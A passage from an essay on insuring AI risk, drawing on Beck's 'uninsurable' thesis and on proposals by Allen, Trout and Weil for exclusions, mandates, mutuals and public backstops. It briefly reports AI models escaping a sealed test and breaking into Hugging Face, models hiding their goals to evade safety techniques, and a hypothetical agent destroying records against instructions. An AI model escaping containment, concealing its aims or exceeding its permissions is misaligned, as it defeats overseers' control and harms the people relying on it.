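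Filings are an uncertain guide to what policies contain. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A record in force allows an insurer to attach the exclusion in that state, but it does not show how many policies carry it. In July a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

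Insurers have made thousands of filings, but fewer separate judgements about AI. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big I, the trade association of independent insurance agents, quotes presenters who attributed more than 60% of the filings they reviewed to seven insurers, and almost 28% to Liberty Mutual and AXA alone. The presenters thought the filings relied heavily on ISO's language. An insurer that adopts a standard form may have done little to assess the risk itself.

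Some in the industry are uneasy about broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by finding cover, so he has an interest in narrower exclusions.

### Specialist policies and their limits

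The oldest specialist product, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018. Through it, Munich Re backs the performance guarantees that companies selling AI systems give their customers. In October 2024, AXA XL extended its cyber insurance to generative AI risks, including poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Geneva Association notes that this extension is mainly for companies that develop and deploy their own models and may not help those that use a service such as ChatGPT. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC is piloting cover for AI-generated content that infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation.

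Coverage limits are modest. Leung and colleagues list $25 million for Armilla, an agency whose policies are backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, and $50 million for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which ties its cover to an audit. Allen cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

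All these amounts are below the $500 million that private insurers provide for each American reactor site. Insurers have had almost seventy years to build up capacity for reactors, and the law requires operators to buy the cover, so the lower limits for AI do not show that it is more dangerous than a reactor. The amount that private insurers will carry is a fair measure of control only when the markets being compared are similarly mature.

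### Allen's argument against the retreat

In the CSIS paper, Allen worries that a lack of cover will slow the adoption of AI. Business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, so he argues that an activity nobody will insure is in effect prohibited for many American businesses. He compares this to 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Without it, the tankers could not unload at most major ports, and Iran's exports fell sharply. He thinks insurers now have similar power over AI, but that most are withdrawing instead of offering cover to firms that meet safety conditions.

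He makes four proposals:

- **An incident database** at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with voluntary anonymous reports modelled on aviation's near-miss system and compulsory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- **A federal-state working group** that would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the resulting gaps and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each line of insurance covers AI.
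- **A government backstop** for catastrophic correlated losses, which Congress would prepare now but introduce in stages.
- **Licensed independent verifiers**, which would check firms' AI systems against auditable standards so that insurers could see what they were insuring.

Allen's evidence that insurers are retreating from AI risks is better than his evidence that AI adoption will suffer. He emphasizes a table, adapted by the Geneva Association from the broker Aon, that lists about 80% of the combinations of AI loss and standard policy type as excluded. But many of those combinations would lack cover even without AI. Employment liability insurance, for example, doesn't cover product recalls. Rosanes cites a survey in which the share of contractors reporting a measurable business impact from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, as the exclusions spread. The contractors may not have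 noticed the exclusions yet, so adoption could still suffer.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop. Allen replies that better information would help that market develop sooner. Gabriel Weil, also a legal scholar, objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for lenient ones, as issuers of securities did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Allen points to licensing and conflict-of-interest rules, which would help, though developers would still pay their verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, funded Allen's research.

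The database and the verifiers would supply information that insurers lack, but insurers would resume covering AI risks only if those risks can be calculated. On this point Allen's diagnosis is the opposite of Beck's, and it has the advantage of being testable. If Allen is right, insurers should exclude fewer AI risks as incident data accumulate.

### Beck's boundary or a new price

AI exclusions don't mark Beck's boundary, because insurers draw them in different places and don't remove the gravest losses first. Leung and colleagues found five products that claim to cover rogue agents and three sets of exclusions that rule them out, so a firm's chance of finding cover depends on which insurer it asks. The exclusions also apply to claims of any size. Berkley's wording would exclude a claim like the C$812 that an Air Canada chatbot cost the airline as readily as a billion-dollar lawsuit. An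 insurer that avoids even the smallest AI claims probably hasn't worked out what to charge for them.

Cyber insurance developed this way, as insurers removed hacking losses from general policies and sold cover for them separately. That market took about twenty years to mature. The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers are already responding to AI by raising premiums or scrutinizing applicants more closely.

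The repricing is incomplete, however. Separate cyber policies were already available when ISO addressed cyber losses in its standard forms, but Trades Coverage found no state-regulated standalone product that contractors could buy to replace the AI cover they lose. This gap may be closing, since Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

AI agents provide better evidence for Beck. On July 10, 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for them. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The people drafting insurers' exclusions were wary of agents before the public learned of this loss of control, as the weak reading of Beck's thesis would predict. But part of the difficulty in insuring agents is contractual. In *As AI Agents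 Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Rooprai and Saini (2026) report that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents raise new questions about those definitions.

The failure of a widely shared model is the AI risk that most resembles Beck's uninsurable dangers. Many customers could suffer losses at once, and better data would not make those losses independent. But as with the trillion-dollar plant, an insurer might refuse coverage only because it lacks the capital, so the refusal would be little evidence of how well the developer controls the model. Customers could make their losses less correlated by dividing their work among several models, although only a handful of companies supply the most capable ones.

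## Catastrophic AI risk and proposals for public cover

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warns that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The company thinks insurers may lack the expertise to cover such an incident, too (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

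This warning comes from the customer, unlike an insurer's refusal, and a company selling shares has reason to list every possible danger because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk that was disclosed. Anthropic gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, as Ortutay notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless thinks the company plays the danger down to sound like a normal business. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a much smaller loss, the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The warning is therefore credible evidence about insurers' capacity, but weak evidence about whether Anthropic can control its models.

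### Beck on AI and the word "uninsurable"

In his 2006 lecture, Beck named artificial intelligence among the technologies that weaken the state's monopoly on the right to use violence. Anthropic's prospectus describes a similar risk, that people might use AI models to build deadly weapons. Beck did not, however, connect his remark to insurance.

Some later writers explicitly apply Beck's theory to AI. Thompson (2024), in *Ulrich Beck*, an introduction for sociology students, calls nuclear power and AI excellent examples of technologies that people see as sources of global risk. By contrast, the independent researcher Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, uses Beck's word "uninsurable" but cites none of his work.

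Trout also uses "uninsurable" differently, to describe a risk whose losses would be so large that nobody could hold the responsible parties, or their insurers, to account. He doesn't infer that the danger is out of control. His proposal assumes that developers could reduce the danger if they had to pay for it, and that assumption contradicts the strong reading of Beck's thesis.

### Three kinds of catastrophic loss

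**A loss above insurers' capital** is the simplest case, since insurers might know the odds and still lack the money, as with the trillion-dollar plant. The failure of a widely shared model could also hit many countries on the same day, which is the spatial part of Beck's de-localization. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. In the paper's worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage erases several trillion dollars of economic output, because it sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover. A state could pay for much of such a loss by taxing and borrowing.

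**A loss nobody can price** is incalculable in Beck's sense, whatever its size. The same researchers estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims come from much less capable systems. Hurricane insurers can reprice every year because next year's storms will be broadly like this year's, but an AI insurer may find that the risk has changed before the policy expires. It can still sell cover with a low limit and a high premium, as insurers often do when they cannot calculate a risk, but it has no sound basis for the price.

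Human extinction is the extreme case of non-compensability, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. It would also be de-localized, and its probability is very hard to estimate, but even a perfect estimate would not make compensation possible. Nolan writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An insurer could accept that figure and still sell extinction cover profitably at any premium, because no claimant would survive. Whether private insurers offer such cover therefore does not show how great the danger is. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments cannot pay for extinction either.

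### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court would award. Because a lawsuit can take no more than the firm's assets, the firm expects to pay for only part of the harm and will take too little care to prevent it. Economists worry more about this lack of care than about the unpaid victims.

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz, along with commitments to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Suppose a developer could pay at most $131 billion, and that its models carry a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage:

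Expected harm to society: 0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion a year.

Expected bill for the developer: 0.001 × $131 billion = $131 million a year.

A precaution that removed the danger for $400 million a year would be well worth it for society, but the developer would lose $269 million a year by taking it. Its shareholders would also lose the value of their shares after a disaster, which gives the firm another reason to be careful, though that loss is also limited.

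Ordinary liability insurance is inadequate if the policy's limit is far below the possible harm. All the proposals below are meant to make developers bear more of the expected cost before a catastrophe, or to ensure that someone can pay for the damage afterwards.

### Trout's mandatory indemnity

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the government indemnify AI developers, that is, promise to pay the damages they would owe. Developers whose models passed a threshold of effective compute would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency.

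American nuclear operators paid fees for a similar indemnity, but the regulator set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout points out that an operator could lower such a fee only by designing a smaller plant, so it did nothing to encourage safe running. He wants fees that follow the risk, set in this order:

1. A government agency estimates how bad various disasters would be.
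2. Every year or so, the agency asks experts, including the developers, how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute.
3. It combines the answers with the estimates of harm to produce a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.

Developers have an obvious reason to understate the risk. Trout's answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method then pays more for answers that turn out to be commoner than the respondents predicted. The main part of the score is

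log(actual share of respondents ÷ predicted share).

If 30% choose "one in a thousand" when the typical prediction was 15%, the ratio is 2 and the score is positive. If 20% choose an answer when the typical prediction was 40%, the ratio is one half and the score is negative. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who believe "one in a thousand" will tend to expect more agreement with that answer than others predict, so honesty raises their expected score if most of the others are honest too. Trout would therefore fill most places with independent experts, ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and fine collusion heavily.

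He recommends spending part of the revenue on safety research. Each developer would rather let a rival pay for research that benefits them all, so the government would add to private contributions under a formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

where each c is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million and the government adds $12 million. Projects that many developers find useful thus get the most public money.

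### Honest answers and unreliable estimates

The scoring method rewards experts for being honest, but they can still all be wrong. Their evidence may also be getting less reliable. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models now get around some safety techniques more successfully, for instance by hiding their goals. The company adds that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how far they pursue the aims their developers intended, "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine.

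This is a serious problem for risk-priced fees, because if the experts didn't notice a danger growing, the fee could stay low.

Errors matter most for extinction. Suppose the agency valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, which would put the harm at $8,000 trillion. The fee for one training run would then be:

| Estimated chance of extinction per training run | Fee |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | $8 million |
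| One in a million | $8 billion |
| One in a thousand | $8 trillion |

The first fee would hardly affect a large developer, while the last would stop it from training the model. No accident record can show which estimate is right. The survey's results would thus determine whether development continued, though Trout presents the survey as a way to set a price.

Even a rough fee might be better than none. Experts who disagree about how great the danger is may agree that one developer's safeguards are worse than another's, and charging that developer more would give it a reason to improve them. But Trout's basic design ties the fee to compute, so the survey would need more detailed questions about safeguards to set fees this way. He acknowledges that the survey method and the research funding need more testing.

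### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident is correlated with an uninsurable one. This avoids setting a price in advance. An example of the smaller accident would be an AI agent that ignores its instructions and destroys one company's records.

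Suppose that releasing this agent carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller accident, the court would have to divide it by the chance that the accident happens:

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion.

A large developer could pay $10 billion but never $10 trillion. The punitive award would also be a thousand times the victim's actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of the actual loss would be constitutional. Trout therefore objects that Weil's method may violate due process and would require a major change in liability law.

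Trout also objects that courts and juries would have to estimate how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe that never happened, and he expects their answers to vary widely. A developer might then get more protection from good lawyers than from better safety work. These objections seem right, although Trout's own survey faces much the same uncertainty, and courts under Weil's proposal would at least have evidence from a real accident.

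They would also need small accidents to happen before large ones. Beck doubted that society could learn about its most dangerous technologies by trial and error, and if he was right about AI, the first accident might be the catastrophe. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face suggests that smaller incidents do sometimes come first, but nobody can promise that they will for every kind of catastrophe.

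### A narrow mandate and an industry mutual

By December 2025 Trout had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and he gave private insurers a larger role. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and fund safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

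Trout finds less scope for this in accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because customers who fear a faulty product can buy from someone else, while strangers harmed by a catastrophe have no such influence. He therefore suggests a mandate limited to the catastrophic AI risks that insurers usually exclude, which would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). A single insurer for the few major developers would not have to underprice the risk to win business from rivals.

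He would bar pure captives, insurers that cover only the company that owns them. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the mandate by moving its own money into a subsidiary and calling it insurance. No outsider would assess the risk, and a disaster that ruined the parent could leave the captive without enough money to pay.

A mutual is better, but developers would still be insuring themselves as a group. It resembles the second layer of American nuclear cover, in which reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. Each developer would have a reason to inspect its rivals because it would share their losses, and developers understand the technology better than most insurers do. But they would also share an interest in keeping contributions low and alarming findings private. The mutual also couldn't cover the largest losses. If five developers could each contribute $50 billion, they would cover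 only a quarter of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

The mandate could also stop development if the mutual refused to cover a model. Allen argues that uninsurable activities are in effect prohibited, and for AI developers the mandate would make that prohibition law. People who think the danger is grave would see this as a merit. But established developers could use their control of the mutual to keep out a new competitor, so somebody independent would have to review refusals.

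### Layers of private and public cover

In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues combine these institutions. The contributors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, though being named as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer businesses AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. To do this, insurers would have to share incident data, agree on standards and test customers' systems directly.

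For the larger losses that biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI could cause, the report instead suggests a mutual for model developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. Catastrophe bonds would bring in capital from outside the insurance industry. But a large AI catastrophe, unlike a hurricane, might also reduce the value of many of the investors' other assets, so they would probably demand a high return.

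The contributors are optimistic about routine losses and fairly pessimistic about catastrophes. They write that AI is becoming harder to insure because agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and they advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. This comes close to Beck's later position that modern dangers are uninsurable "in their ultimate effects".

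A government backstop can subsidise the risks it is meant to cover. If the state pays for losses above $10 billion and charges nothing, as it charges nothing in advance for terrorism cover, a developer has little financial reason to prevent losses above that amount. Trout's 2024 paper makes the good counterargument that governments cannot credibly refuse to rescue victims or a critical industry after a disaster, so developers already have an implicit subsidy, which a fee would reduce. This argument supports a backstop with a risk-based fee, but not a free one.

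### Can a state price what insurers cannot?

A state can raise far more money than a private insurer, and it can compel every developer to take part and disclose information. These advantages help most with losses above insurers' capital, where the obstacle is money. Compulsory disclosure would also improve estimates, but developers cannot disclose what they don't know. A model that concealed its objectives from its developer could also mislead a government's evaluators, unless they had better methods.

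When a state charges for a risk that nobody can estimate, it is making a political decision about how much to discourage the activity. Trout partly acknowledges this when he also describes his fee as a Pigouvian tax, which makes a firm pay for the harm it imposes on others. Such a tax can be worth having even if the estimate behind it is poor. For extinction, the fee could only be a tax, because no compensation could be paid afterwards.

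Calling a compulsory fund insurance could mislead people, however. Beck warned in his lecture that politicians might feel forced to "proclaim a security which they cannot honour", because voters punish a failure to act more than an overreaction. A minister could present the fund as proof that AI risk is under control, when it only shows that the state has agreed to pay for some of the damage.

The design of public cover determines how much it would hide Beck's boundary. Trout's 2024 scheme deliberately removes insurers as intermediaries, so nobody could observe private insurers refusing the risks it covers. The survey would provide published probabilities instead. These are more informative than a refusal, but respondents would not have to pay if a catastrophe they had called unlikely occurred. The later proposals keep private insurers in the lower layers of cover. If those insurers had to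 publish how much they would carry without public help, and why they stopped there, the state could pay for larger losses without hiding the boundary.
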